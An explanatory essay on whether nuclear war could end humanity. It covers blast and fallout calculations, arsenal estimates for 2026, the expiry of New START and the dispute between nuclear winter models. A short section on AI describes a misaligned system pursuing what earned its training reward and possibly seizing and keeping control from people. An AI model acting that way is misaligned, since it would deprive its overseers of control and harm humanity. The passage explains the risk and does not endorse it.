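# Nuclear war, human extinction and the risks from advanced AI

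## What the question asks and the terms it needs

A nuclear war is a war in which at least one side uses nuclear weapons. The United States is the only country to have used them in war, against the Japanese cities of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, when no other state had any. No two nuclear-armed states have ever used nuclear weapons against each other, so researchers base their views of a war involving thousands of warheads on weapons tests, calculations, computer models and comparisons with other disasters. They disagree about whether anyone would survive such a war.

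Steven Starr, a scientist with the campaign group Physicians for Social Responsibility, argues in the Federation of American Scientists' *Nuclear War, Nuclear Winter, and Human Extinction* that smoke from burning cities would block sunlight for a decade and cause a mass extinction like the one that killed the dinosaurs. He calls the arsenals "a self-destruct mechanism for the human race". The outcome he predicts in detail, however, is that most humans would starve, and he concedes that human extinction is debatable. Truthout's *There Can Be No Winners in a Nuclear War* makes no such concession, and says that even a war fought with less than half of the American or Russian strategic weapons "would destroy the human race".

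The researcher Jeffrey Ladish takes the contrary view. In *Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction*, he put the chance of extinction below 1% even if the United States, Russia and China fired all their nuclear weapons. His calculations suggest that blast and radiation could not reach everyone, and he expects some people to survive even severe climate change. He doubts the most pessimistic climate models, but accepts that if they are right, most people would probably starve. He and Starr therefore agree more than their titles suggest, but they disagree about whether anyone would survive and how much that matters.

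This dispute is old. Sagan (1983), the astronomer who did most to publicise nuclear winter, complained that some policymakers dismissed talk of extinction as alarmist, even though physicists who had helped build the American and Soviet arsenals had given equally dire warnings.

### Three questions

People who argue about whether nuclear war would "end humanity" are often asking different questions. One is whether a nuclear war could kill everyone. Another is whether it could leave survivors and still ruin humanity's future. A third is whether it could raise the chance of some other catastrophe, especially one from artificial intelligence. Even a confident "no" to the first question doesn't answer the other two.

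Extinction is the death of every human being. A war that killed 99% of the roughly eight billion people now alive would be by far the worst event in history, but it would not be extinction, because about 80 million people would survive. Civilisational collapse is the loss of industry, large states and long-distance trade across most of the world, temporarily or permanently, with some people surviving.

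An existential catastrophe is extinction, or any other event that permanently destroys most of humanity's future potential. A collapse would not qualify if the survivors' descendants rebuilt after some centuries, but it would if humanity never recovered. Baum (2015), in *The Risk of Nuclear Winter*, treats whether survivors would recover as the question of "paramount importance". He argues that small groups of survivors would be very vulnerable to the next disaster and might never rebuild. He also holds that a few billion deaths are a small loss compared with the loss of all future generations. That is a moral judgement, and someone who rejects it can still think nuclear war is among the worst things that could happen.

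A risk factor raises the probability of an existential catastrophe but need not be one itself. Nuclear war could be a risk factor even if it could never kill everyone, so there are two kinds of risk to estimate. The direct risk is that the war's own effects, including the famine that follows, cause extinction. The indirect risk is that the war makes a later catastrophe more likely.

A commenter on *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that asking whether current arsenals can cause extinction "misses most of the existential risk from nuclear weapons". The commenter's concern was that war among the nuclear powers could wreck international cooperation, undo some of the luckier features of liberal democracy, or lead states to release biological weapons when defences against them were in ruins. Nobody has measured these effects, but if the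 commenter is right, Ladish's figure of under 1% leaves out most of the risk.

### What a nuclear weapon does

A nuclear weapon gets its energy from splitting heavy atoms, and in most modern warheads that first explosion sets off a second one that also fuses light atoms. The weapon releases this energy in less than a millionth of a second, turning itself and the air around it into a fireball. A flash of heat arrives first, burning exposed skin and igniting flammable material. The fireball also drives out a blast wave of compressed air that knocks down buildings and throws debris. Prompt radiation, the neutrons and gamma rays released in roughly the first minute, can kill people near the explosion, though with large weapons most of those people are already within lethal range of the heat and blast.

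Fallout is radioactive debris that drifts downwind and settles after the explosion. How much lands nearby depends on the height of the explosion. In a ground burst, the fireball sucks up soil, which mixes with the radioactive remains of the weapon and drops back within hours or days. An air burst spreads the blast over a wider area and leaves little lethal fallout on the ground. Ladish notes that war planners therefore tend to favour air bursts against cities and industry, and to reserve ground bursts for hardened targets such as missile silos. Soot from fires that merge over a burning city may have an effect far beyond the target by causing nuclear winter, the years of cold and dim sunlight that Starr has in mind.

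Weapons designers measure the strength of an explosion, its yield, by the amount of TNT that would release the same energy. A kiloton is a thousand tons of TNT and a megaton is a million. The Hiroshima bomb had a yield of about 15 kilotons. Sagan (1983), in *The Nuclear Winter*, gave two megatons as roughly typical of a strategic warhead, meaning one built to strike an enemy's homeland from long range. Ladish puts today's average closer to 100 kilotons.

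The fall in yield has reduced the area each warhead can destroy by a smaller proportion. The radius of blast damage grows roughly with the cube root of the yield, so the area grows with the yield to the power of two-thirds. A warhead with ten times the yield flattens about 4.6 times the area. Ten 100-kiloton warheads, spaced so that their blast areas don't overlap, destroy about twice as much ground as a single one-megaton warhead.

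### Deterrence and the second strike

Nuclear states say they keep their weapons for deterrence, which means preventing an attack by threatening a response so damaging that attacking would not be worthwhile. The threat is credible only if the weapons can survive an attack. Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a first attack.

Suppose a state owns 300 warheads and an enemy's first strike destroys nine in ten of them, leaving thirty. If the enemy's missile defences stop half of those, fifteen get through, and the enemy might conceivably accept that damage in a desperate crisis. The weaker state can respond by building more warheads, or by hiding them on submarines and mobile launchers. It can also prepare to launch on warning, which means firing as soon as its sensors report incoming missiles and before they land. Launching on warning protects the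 weapons but leaves very little time to find out whether the report is true. It relies heavily on nuclear command and control, which is the people, sensors, communications and procedures a state uses to detect an attack, decide whether to use nuclear weapons and order their use.

### The arsenals in late 2026

Nine states have nuclear weapons. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook, estimates that they had 12,187 warheads in total in January 2026. About 9,745 were in military stockpiles, available for use, and the rest were retired and awaiting dismantlement. About 4,012 of the stockpiled warheads were deployed with missiles and aircraft, including between 2,100 and 2,200 on ballistic missiles at high alert, nearly all of them American or Russian.

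Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025), in *Status of World Nuclear Forces*, a tally that they have since updated to 2026, break the total down by country:

| State | Military stockpile | Retired, awaiting dismantlement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | 1,020 | 5,420 |
| United States | 3,700 | 1,342 | 5,042 |
| China | 620 | 0 | 620 |
| France | 290 | 80 | 370 |
| United Kingdom | 225 | 0 | 225 |
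| India | 190 | 0 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 170 | 0 | 170 |
| Israel | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| North Korea | 60 | 0 | 60 |

These are outside estimates, some of them rough, and governments are becoming more secretive. France announced in early 2026 it would stop publishing its figures.

The world total of nuclear warheads peaked at about 70,300 in 1986, and most of the reduction since then came in the 1990s. The total still falls slightly each year, but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling retired warheads. The number of usable warheads rose by about 130 during 2025.

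The old peak matters to the extinction argument because Ladish's conclusion is about present arsenals, and he says that many more warheads could change it. Shulman (2020), in *Comment on "Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction"*, agreed with him about current stockpiles but pointed out how cheaply they could grow. He put the marginal cost of a weapon at about $20 million. At that price, 50,000 more would cost a trillion dollars, not counting most of the missiles to carry them. The American military budget at the time was over $700 billion a year.

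China's nuclear arsenal is growing faster than any other. Zhang (2026), in *China's Nuclear Buildup*, counts about 290 warheads in 2019 and 620 now, along with some 320 new silos for long-range missiles. The US Defense Department expects more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. Some American officials think China is trying to match the United States. Zhang, working from Chinese-language sources, attributes the build-up to worry about the second strike. He argues that once Beijing came to regard the United States as its main adversary, it concluded that American missile defences and weapons aimed at Chinese launchers could leave it unable to retaliate. If he is right, the eventual size of the Chinese force will depend heavily on what the United States builds.

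The forecasts deserve some caution. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, note that in 1984 American military intelligence thought China might have more than 800 warheads by 1994, but in 2020 the Pentagon put the number in the low 200s. They find no evidence that the present expansion will lead to parity. The Pentagon's highest projection, 1,500 warheads by 2035, would still be less than half the current American stockpile. China also appears to store nearly all its warheads separately from its missiles.

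New START, the last treaty limiting the two largest nuclear arsenals, expired on 5 February 2026. The United States and Russia signed it in 2010, and it capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023. In September 2025, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, Russia proposed that both sides keep to the central limits for a year after the treaty ended. The United States did not reply. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* points out that there is now no treaty cap on strategic nuclear weapons for the first time since 1972. The expiry also ended the official declarations that outsiders used to check their estimates.

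Nothing has replaced it. Presidents Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks without setting a date. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, called this "useful but woefully insufficient" in *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), because the same states had said as much in 2022 and had held formal talks on nuclear matters since 2010. China has consistently refused three-way reductions, arguing that its arsenal is by far the smallest of the three, Reuters reported in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

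### Where AI comes in

Advanced AI means AI that can do most or all intellectual work at least as well as human experts. Such a system is misaligned if it pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend. It need not be malicious or conscious. Developers train AI systems by rewarding some results over others, and a system can learn to pursue whatever earned the reward instead of what its developers wanted. The fear is that a sufficiently capable misaligned system could take control from people and keep it, which would be an existential catastrophe even if many people survived.

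The militarisation of AI is its development mainly for military advantage, under military control, secrecy and time pressure. It could connect nuclear war and AI in both directions. Armed forces that rely on AI might get into a nuclear war unintentionally. A nuclear war or great-power conflict (war, or rivalry close to war, between the most powerful states) might push governments to build advanced AI faster and less carefully.

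Public discussion tends to start with the scenario of an algorithm launching missiles on its own. Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, observes that governments have found it easy to disavow this scenario, though they have made no formal commitment against it. Its researchers expect the consequences of military AI to depend more on how armed forces work it into their training, doctrine and routines than on what any single model can do.

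### What kinds of evidence there are

Physicists can calculate how much ground a given number of warheads would burn, flatten or contaminate, and those calculations nearly settle whether the weapons could kill everyone directly. They don't show who would survive the following decade, so researchers estimate that with climate models, which convert an assumed quantity of soot into temperatures and rainfall, and food models, which convert the weather into harvests and calories. The accuracy of both depends on the soot assumption, and neither can predict whether people would share food or fight over it.

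Historians can study societies that lost much of their population or their institutions to learn whether recovery is possible and roughly how long it took, but none of these cases involved the whole world at once. Past false alarms are evidence of how warning systems and officers fail, but they can't be used to reliably estimate how often such failures end in war. Forecasters estimate probabilities that nobody can calculate. Their accuracy can be checked on ordinary political events but not on extinction, because nobody would be alive afterward to check it.

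The evidence on AI is thinner. Researchers have run simulated nuclear crises with language models and human players, but these show how the participants behave when nothing is at stake. Strategic theorists work out which new capabilities would give a state reason to strike first, or to fear that it was about to be struck. Their arguments can show how a war might start without establishing how likely that is.

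## Physical calculations of blast, heat and fallout

A nuclear explosion kills within a limited area, so one can test whether the world's arsenals could kill everyone directly by comparing the area where people live with the total area that all the warheads could destroy or contaminate. Ladish makes this comparison with numbers he deliberately sets too high, reasoning that if an exaggerated arsenal can't reach everyone, the real one can't either.

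### Blast and heat

Ladish assumes 14,000 warheads, about the world total when he wrote, and gives each a yield of one megaton. He takes the area of destruction from Nukemap, an online calculator of weapon effects. A one-megaton explosion knocks down most houses within about 7 km, an area of 155 square km in which the blast wave raises the air pressure by at least 5 pounds per square inch (psi). That radius is consistent with *The Effects of Nuclear War*, a report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, which gives a pressure of more than 5 psi four miles (6.4 km) from a one-megaton air burst. Many people inside the circle would survive, but Ladish counts them all as dead. The total area destroyed is 14,000 × 155, or 2.17 million square km.

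He compares this with a land surface of 510 million square km, but that is the surface of the whole Earth, including the oceans. Land covers only about 149 million square km, so the warheads would flatten about 1.5% of it, not 0.4%. The error matters more in his next step, where he takes urban areas to be 2% of the land. This gives him 10.2 million square km of urban area, nearly five times the area destroyed. The correct figure is about 3 million, less than one and a half times the area destroyed. A perfectly aimed attack with an arsenal this large could therefore flatten most of the world's urban area, but it would still miss the countryside, where well over a billion people live.

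The area a warhead flattens grows with the two-thirds power of its yield, which follows from the scaling law in *The Effects of Nuclear Weapons*, the US government's technical handbook. A 1-megaton warhead flattens about 155 square km, so a 100-kiloton warhead flattens 155 × 0.1^(2/3), or about 33 square km. If the 9,745 warheads now in military stockpiles all had that smaller yield, they would flatten about 325,000 square km, which is a little less than the area of Germany and about 0.2% of the world's land.

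An average of 100 kilotons is probably too low. Kristensen and Korda list 90 kilotons for the most common American submarine warhead, but 300 or more for the warheads on American land-based missiles and up to 800 for some Russian ones. If every warhead yielded 300 kilotons, the total area destroyed would be about 680,000 square km, still under half of one per cent of the Earth's land. Most of those warheads are in storage, so the opening exchange of a war would destroy less.

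This calculation leaves out heat, which in clear weather can cause fatal burns beyond the area where houses collapse, and fires can spread further still. Even if heat and fire tripled the lethal area, the arsenal of 300-kiloton warheads would cover about 1.4% of the world's land. However, area is a poor guide to the number of deaths because people are concentrated in small areas. An attack on 0.2% of the world's land could kill hundreds of millions of people if it hit the largest cities.

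### Fallout

Ladish's result for fallout is much less reassuring. He assumes that every warhead explodes on the ground, and he counts the area where the dose rate is at least 100 rads per hour. A rad is a unit of absorbed radiation, and about 400 rads received over a short time kill roughly half of the people exposed. By his figures, a one-megaton ground burst contaminates about 8,000 square km to that level, so 14,000 of them would contaminate 112 million square km, or three-quarters of all land. Ladish accepts that this area is presumably enough to cover every inhabited place, and that in principle such an attack might kill everyone.

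The total area contaminated by fallout falls steeply with smaller warheads. In *Residual Nuclear Radiation and Fallout*, the handbook's chapter on the subject, the length of the area above 100 rads per hour grows with the yield to the power of 0.45 and its width with the yield to the power of 0.60, so the area grows with the yield to the power of 1.05, almost in direct proportion. Cutting the yield tenfold cuts the blast area by a factor of 4.6 but the fallout area by a factor of 11. A 100-kiloton ground burst contaminates about 710 square km, so 9,745 of them would contaminate 6.9 million square km, or 5% of the Earth's land. At 300 kilotons each, they would contaminate 22 million square km, or 15%.

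Even Ladish's 112 million square km would leave gaps, because the contaminated areas would overlap. If 14,000 of them fell at random across the world's land, they would cover about 53% of it (1 − e^(−0.75), where 0.75 is their combined area as a share of the land) and leave 47% below the threshold. An actual war would leave far more land below the threshold, since the attackers would concentrate on a few countries. The handbook's cigar-shaped fallout patterns are also averages, and wind and rain would create hot spots and gaps that nobody could predict.

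Targeting also makes the worst case less likely, because most warheads aimed at cities and industry would probably be air bursts. Smoke from the fires they start could still harm countries that no warhead or fallout reaches. Ladish expects a war between NATO, Russia and China to spare Africa, South America and Australia. Australia's inclusion is doubtful, since it is an American ally and hosts American military facilities. Neutral countries could also be attacked. Early American plans for a war with the Soviet Union included strikes on China, whether or not China had joined in. But attackers would have little reason to strike most of the southern hemisphere, and fallout that drifted there would lose most of its radioactivity on the way.

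### How fast fallout decays

Fallout contains hundreds of kinds of radioactive atom. The ones that decay fastest give off most of the early radiation and soon disappear, so the dose rate drops quickly at first and then more slowly. The handbook's rule of thumb is that the dose rate falls tenfold for every sevenfold increase in the time since the explosion. The rule is accurate to within about 25% for the first two weeks and to within a factor of two for about six months. After that, the dose rate falls faster than the rule predicts.

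If the dose rate at a place is 100 rads per hour one hour after the explosion, it falls to 10 rads per hour after seven hours, 1 after 49 hours (about two days) and 0.1 after 343 hours (about two weeks). Someone who stayed in the open from the first hour would receive about 340 rads over those two weeks, which could well be fatal. A shelter that blocked nine-tenths of the radiation would reduce the dose to 34 rads, too little to cause serious radiation sickness. Ladish points out that people could dig such a shelter in a day or two with a shovel and some boards.

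Ladish's line at 100 rads per hour also exaggerates the danger at its far end. Fallout maps of this kind show what the dose rate would have been one hour after the explosion if all the fallout had already landed. In a 15-mile-per-hour wind, fallout takes about half a day to reach the far end of a one-megaton plume, some 320 km away. By then the dose rate there is about 5 rads per hour. Someone who stayed outdoors there permanently would receive about 230 rads in all, much of it spread over months and years.

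Closer to the explosion, two weeks in shelter may not be enough. Where the rate is 1,000 rads per hour after the first hour, it is still 1 rad per hour after two weeks, and someone who lived outdoors from then on would receive nearly 300 rads over the next four weeks. People there would have to stay under cover most of the day or leave for cleaner ground. Many would have run out of water or food by then.

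All these figures concern radiation from outside the body. People would also breathe in fallout and consume it in food and water, and the handbook calls those doses unpredictable because they depend so much on circumstances. It considers radioactive iodine probably the main danger, since cows that graze on contaminated grass pass it into their milk. Ladish doesn't assess internal exposure. Such exposure would cause cancers and other illness for years, but the finest particles, which travel furthest, settle thinly and after losing much of their radioactivity, so it is hard to see how they could kill everyone in places far from any target.

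### Power stations and long-lasting fallout

An attacker could make the contamination last longer by striking nuclear power stations. Reactors and stores of spent fuel hold far more radioactive material than a warhead does, and a direct hit could throw some of it into the air. Much of this material decays slowly, so waiting two weeks in a shelter would not help much. Ladish argues that the fuel would spread several hundred kilometres at most, making large regions uninhabitable without endangering humanity as a whole. He offers no calculation and says the question needs a longer analysis. Fine particles lifted by a ground burst can travel around the world, so his limit is too strict for all the material, but it is more plausible for contamination heavy enough to force people to leave. The world also has only a few hundred power reactors, most of them in the northern hemisphere.

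Radiological weapons are nuclear weapons designed to produce long-lasting fallout. A designer adds material that becomes radioactive when neutrons from the explosion strike it, a technique called salting. Weapons scientists have used it in tests to trace where fallout goes. The best-known proposal is the cobalt bomb, which would produce cobalt-60, with a half-life of about five years. In principle, the contaminated area could stay lethal for longer than people could remain in shelters.

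For the same number of atoms, longer-lasting fallout is less intense, because each atom decays only once. Cobalt-60 has a half-life about 240 times that of iodine-131, which is found in fallout, so the same number of atoms initially undergoes about 1/240 as many decays per hour. An attacker therefore has to spread much more material to make the ground lethal. Ladish concludes that covering the Earth would cost about as much as the largest existing arsenals and would serve no military purpose. He thinks this is probably why no state has deployed such weapons in large numbers.

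Critics object that Ladish considered only existing designs, and that the range of possible designs is very wide. A state that feared losing its ordinary weapons to a first strike might want a device that it could set off on its own territory and that no missile defence could stop. Russia claims to have developed a 100-megaton underwater weapon, which some reports describe as radiological. Ladish doubts that Russia would build many of them. In the discussion of his post, he guessed at about a 3% chance that states would adopt long-lasting fallout weapons as a strategy in the next 70 years. His case against extinction by radiological weapons therefore depends on what states choose to build, and is weaker than his case about blast.

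### Much larger arsenals

Shulman argued that future nuclear arsenals could be far larger than those of the 1980s, when arsenals peaked and the world was much poorer. When he wrote, the United States was spending about a thirtieth of its output on its armed forces, down from a peak of about a tenth in the 1950s and 1960s, when the Soviet share was higher. He considered what would happen if the United States and China each raised military spending to the 1950s US share and spent half of it on nuclear weapons. At $50 million to $100 million per long-range missile, he estimated that each country could produce more than 20,000 missiles, with several warheads on each, and that the total could reach millions of warheads in about a decade.

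The estimate is roughly right, though "millions" is at the high end. A tenth of American output was then about $2.1 trillion a year, and half of that would buy 21,000 missiles at $50 million each. If each missile carried five warheads, and the four extra ones cost $20 million apiece, as Shulman assumed, a missile would cost $130 million. The same budget would then buy about 8,000 missiles a year, carrying 40,000 warheads. After ten years each country would have about 400,000 warheads. Reaching millions would require cheaper production, which Shulman expected at that scale.

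The money available has grown since he wrote. American military spending was $954 billion in 2025 and the world total was a record $2.9 trillion, according to Vision IAS's *Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) Yearbook 2026 Released* (2026). But recent projects suggest that building missiles is harder than his prices imply. Kristensen and Korda report that Sentinel, the next American land-based missile, is at least four years late and about 81% over its original budget, and that Russia's Sarmat missile is more than eight years late. A government that treated the task as an emergency might do better. The United States also already has some of the materials, including nearly 20,000 plutonium cores stored at a plant in Texas in addition to its intact warheads.

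AI could remove much of the economic limit on arsenals. Shulman noted that they could be orders of magnitude larger if AI and robotics greatly increased economic growth. An economy ten times the size could build ten times as many weapons with the same share of its output. It is less clear why a state would want so many, when a few hundred warheads that can survive a first strike already threaten enormous damage. Missile defence might be a reason, because a state facing a defence that stopped 99 of every 100 warheads would need to launch about 100 for each one it expected to get through.

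The table applies the same scaling rules to larger arsenals. The blast figures assume that no two areas overlap, and the fallout figures assume that every warhead explodes on the ground.

| Arsenal | Blast area (million square km) | Share of land | Fallout area (million square km) | Share of land |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ladish's upper bound: 14,000 at 1 megaton | 2.17 | 1.5% | 112 | 75% |
| Today's stockpiles: 9,745 at 100 kilotons | 0.33 | 0.2% | 6.9 | 5% |
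| Today's stockpiles: 9,745 at 300 kilotons | 0.68 | 0.5% | 22 | 15% |
| Ten times today's, at 100 kilotons | 3.3 | 2.2% | 69 | 47% |
| Ten times today's, at 300 kilotons | 6.8 | 4.5% | 220 | 148% |
| One million at 100 kilotons | 33 | 22% | 713 | about 480% |

With ten times as many warheads, blast still could not reach everyone, because more than 95% of the world's land would be outside the blast areas. But even at 100 kilotons each, the total blast area would slightly exceed the world's urban land, so comparing the two no longer shows that some urban land would escape. At 300 kilotons each, the areas contaminated by fallout would add up to more than all the world's land, though if they fell at random they would overlap and miss about 23% of it.

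Shelters would still protect people, but they would have to stay inside longer. Ten times as much fallout on the same ground takes about seven times as long to decay to a given dose rate, so a two-week stay becomes about fourteen weeks. Few improvised shelters would hold enough food and water for that. The other protections depend on governments choosing to use air bursts against cities and not to attack most countries, and governments could reverse those choices. A state with 100,000 warheads would have less need to save them for its main enemy.

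Shulman added that states fighting an all-out war in the future would probably use other weapons alongside nuclear ones, including engineered diseases and swarms of drones that might kill people who had survived the blast and fallout in bunkers. Ladish's calculations don't cover such a combination.

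## Climate models of smoke from burning cities

Most of the argument about extinction depends on smoke from burning cities, because the smoke could harm countries far from any target. That harm would follow from a series of events, and researchers understand the later events much better than the earlier ones.

### From explosion to cold

A warhead's heat ignites paper, curtains and other light material kilometres away. The blast wave then puts out some of those fires and starts others by breaking gas pipes and scattering burning debris. If enough buildings burn at once, the fires can merge into a firestorm, in which hot air rises in a single column and draws in wind from all sides. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (Hess, 2020) lists the usual conditions for a firestorm, which weapons researchers took from the mass fires of the Second World War. At least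 1.3 square km must be on fire, with half the buildings burning at the same time, at least 4 grams of fuel per square centimetre of ground, and wind below 3.6 metres per second. Hiroshima burned in a firestorm but Nagasaki did not, probably because its terrain is uneven.

A large fire runs short of oxygen and leaves some of its carbon as soot, or black carbon, which absorbs sunlight. How long the soot stays in the air depends on how high it rises. In the troposphere, the lowest layer of the atmosphere, rain washes it out within days or weeks. Soot can stay for years in the stratosphere, the next layer up, because there is no rain there. The stratosphere begins at about 11 km at the latitude of Hamburg and at 16 km or more over India.

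Soot can reach the stratosphere even if the fire doesn't carry it all the way, because sunlight heats the soot, which warms the surrounding air, and the warm air lifts the soot as it rises. *Nuclear Winter Responses to Nuclear War Between the United States and Russia* (Coupe, Bardeen and colleagues, 2019) cites forest fires in British Columbia in August 2017, which put a few tenths of a teragram (Tg, a million tonnes) of smoke at about 12 km. The smoke warmed the air by about 7°C and climbed above 20 km within a few weeks, although only a few per cent of it was black carbon. This is good evidence that smoke can rise this way from 12 km, but it doesn't show how much soot a burning modern city would send to that height.

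Once in the stratosphere, soot spreads around the world and dims the sunlight at the ground. Land cools within weeks and the oceans cool over years. Less water evaporates, so less rain falls.

### How much soot a war would make

Modellers estimate the soot by multiplying five quantities:

soot in the upper atmosphere = area burned × fuel per unit of area × share of the fuel that burns × soot per unit of fuel burned × share of the soot that rises high enough

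*Atmospheric effects and societal consequences of regional scale nuclear conflicts* (2007) applied this method to a war in which India and Pakistan each explode fifty 15-kiloton weapons over cities. Toon, Turco and colleagues assumed that each weapon would burn 13 square km, as at Hiroshima, and that rain would remove a fifth of the soot as it rose. Their work led to the figure of 5 Tg of soot that later modellers used.

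*Environmental consequences of nuclear war* (Brian Toon, Alan Robock and Richard Turco, Physics Today, 2008) estimates a city's fuel from its population. For cities in rich countries, the estimate is 11 tonnes per person plus 8,000 tonnes per square km. A district with 20,000 people per square km would then hold 228,000 tonnes of fuel per square km, or about 23 grams per square centimetre. The 2007 estimate halves the amount for cities in poorer countries.

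The central column below reproduces the 5 Tg figure. The area burned and the share that rises are the values Toon and his colleagues used, and the other three are round numbers chosen for illustration.

| Factor | 20% lower | Central | 20% higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area burned per weapon (square km) | 10.4 | 13 | 15.6 |
| Fuel (grams per square cm) | 24 | 30 | 36 |
| Share of fuel that burns | 64% | 80% | 96% |
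| Soot per unit of fuel burned | 1.6% | 2% | 2.4% |
| Share of soot that rises high enough | 64% | 80% | 96% |
| Soot from 100 weapons | 1.6 Tg | 5.0 Tg | 12.4 Tg |

The highest result is more than seven times the lowest, although no factor is more than 20% from its central value. Halving all five factors would leave 0.16 Tg, 1/32 of the central estimate. Errors in different directions would partly cancel out, but some of these errors would probably be in the same direction. For example, a district with little fuel is also less likely to have a firestorm, so a smaller share of its soot would rise high.

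The amount of soot grows much more slowly than explosive yield. Toon and colleagues estimated 180 Tg for a war between the United States and Russia with 4,400 weapons of 100 kilotons each. That war would have about 290 times the yield of the India-Pakistan war but produce only 36 times the soot, presumably because the attackers would run out of dense city centres to hit.

### Simulations since 1983

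In 1982 the atmospheric chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks suggested that smoke from burning forests could darken the sky for weeks after a nuclear war. Turco, Toon, Sagan and two colleagues modelled the effect in 1983 and found that burning cities would matter more. Their main case was a war of 5,000 megatons. They used a one-dimensional model, which calculates how temperature varies with height but has no winds, coasts or seas. They also assumed that the smoke spread instantly and evenly over the northern hemisphere (Physics Today, 1985). Also in 1983, the Soviet researchers Vladimir Aleksandrov and Georgiy Stenchikov ran the first three-dimensional simulation. In their results, the oceans reduced the cooling, but the continents still became much colder.

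By 1990 researchers had scaled back the most extreme predictions. In *Climate and Smoke*, published that year, Turco, Toon and colleagues estimated that the most likely amount of soot from a full-scale war would cool land in northern mid-latitudes by an average of 10 to 20°C in midsummer. Interest faded with the end of the Cold War. In 2007 Robock and colleagues simulated 150 Tg of soot from a war between the United States and Russia, using a modern model that joined the atmosphere to a full ocean. Coupe and colleagues repeated the simulation in 2019 with a more detailed model in which soot particles could stick together, grow and fall out sooner.

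### The 150 Tg case

Both models cooled the world by about 9°C at the lowest point. The regional results below come from the 2019 simulation.

| Place | Temperature after 150 Tg of soot |
|---|---|
| World average | More than 7°C below normal in the first year |
| Continental North America and Eurasia | 20°C or more below normal for up to three summers |
| Iowa | Daily minimum above freezing only once in two years |
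| Ukraine | Daily minimum often near or below freezing for the first two summers, about 5°C in the third |
| China | Only the south-east stays above freezing in summer |
| Parts of Scandinavia | Warmer than normal in the first two winters, because of changed winds |

In the second summer, average temperatures were below freezing north of a line through northern Texas, Arkansas and Missouri. The growing season, measured in consecutive frost-free days, fell below 50 days across much of the American interior and below 25 days everywhere in Russia. Worldwide rainfall dropped by up to 58%, though some deserts became wetter. The Asian summer monsoon collapsed and did not return for at least seven years.

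Sunlight at the ground stayed below 40% of normal for three years and took about ten years to recover. Less than 2 Tg of soot was left in the air by then, compared with 19 Tg in the older model. Average temperatures were still 0.5 to 1°C below normal up to 15 years after the war, because the oceans warm slowly and sea ice had spread.

Coupe and colleagues call this "a near worst case scenario". They also chose the amount of soot and its starting height as inputs, spreading 150 Tg evenly over the United States and Russia at roughly 9 to 13 km. Their simulation is therefore evidence of what that much soot would do at that height, but not that a war would put it there.

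A third climate model produced much less cooling, which also makes the agreement between the first two less reassuring. *Site of asteroid impact changed the history of life on Earth*, a study of the extinction of the dinosaurs, simulated 200 Tg of soot in this third model. The world cooled by 2 to 3°C, and land by 4 to 5°C. Cooling the world by 8 to 10°C took about 1,500 Tg, ten times the nuclear case. The soot came from an asteroid impact, so the comparison is loose. Without runs of both models on identical soot, it is hard to know how much of the gap comes from the models themselves.

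### The dispute over India and Pakistan

In 2014, Michael Mills and colleagues simulated the India-Pakistan war, starting with 5 Tg of soot at 9 to 13.5 km. Within a couple of weeks, 60 to 70% of the soot was in the stratosphere. Average surface temperatures fell to their lowest in 1,000 years, and frost shortened growing seasons by up to 40 days.

However, scientists at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, concluded that the same hundred explosions would not cause a nuclear winter. *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (Reisner, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2018) used the same global climate model, but simulated the fireball and the fire to calculate how much soot would form and how high it would rise. In the simulation, most of the soot stayed low enough for rain to remove it, and the soot's effects on global temperature became indistinguishable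 from natural variation within five years.

| | Mills and colleagues | Reisner and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Indian and Pakistani cities | A suburb of Atlanta |
| Fuel (grams per square cm) | 12.6 to 94.5 in the main targets | About 1 |
| Fire | Firestorm, by assumption | Simulated for 40 minutes, no firestorm |
| Soot | 5 Tg | 3.7 Tg |
| Starting height | 9 to 13.5 km | Mostly below 9 km |
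| Time for the soot to fall to 37% | 8.4 years | 4.2 years |

When Reisner and colleagues placed 5 Tg of soot at the greater height, they simulated much the same climate as earlier researchers had. The two groups therefore agree fairly well about what soot does once it is high up, but disagree about how the fire behaves.

The studies reached similar totals for soot from opposite assumptions. Reisner and colleagues started with far less fuel but assumed that all the carbon that burned became soot, which by their own estimate overstates the amount by a factor of 10 to 100. Correcting for that would reduce their 3.7 Tg to between 0.04 and 0.4 Tg.

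Robock, Toon and Charles Bardeen published a critique in 2019, and the Los Alamos group answered it in *Reply to Comment by Robock et al* (2019). The critics' main complaint was that an Atlanta suburb has too little fuel for a firestorm, and less than a tenth as much per square km as any of the 100 South Asian urban areas in the scenario. Reisner and colleagues ran their fire model again with more fuel. Four times the fuel produced about twice the soot, and 72 times the fuel produced only about six times as much, because the fire ran out of oxygen. Six times 3.7 Tg is 22 Tg, or between 0.2 and 2.2 Tg after the same correction. If their fire model is right, the simple multiplication above exaggerates the effect of dense cities.

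The critics also objected to the dry air in the simulation. When moisture in a rising plume condenses, it releases heat that pushes the plume higher. Reisner and colleagues conceded that this effect needs more research, but pointed out that the resulting rain would also wash soot out. The missing moisture is probably the most important gap in their work, because the dispute is about how high the soot rises. They conceded less about the length of the simulation. The fires in Hiroshima, Hamburg and Tokyo burned for hours, but the Los Alamos group argued that most of the soot able to reach the upper atmosphere comes from the first rapid burning of light material such as paper.

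They accepted that they had not produced a firestorm. They think one is unlikely in Indian and Pakistani cities, because concrete burns poorly and collapsed buildings would smother the fires inside them. Hess thinks the question is still open, and calls for surveys of real buildings and experiments on whether modern materials burn.

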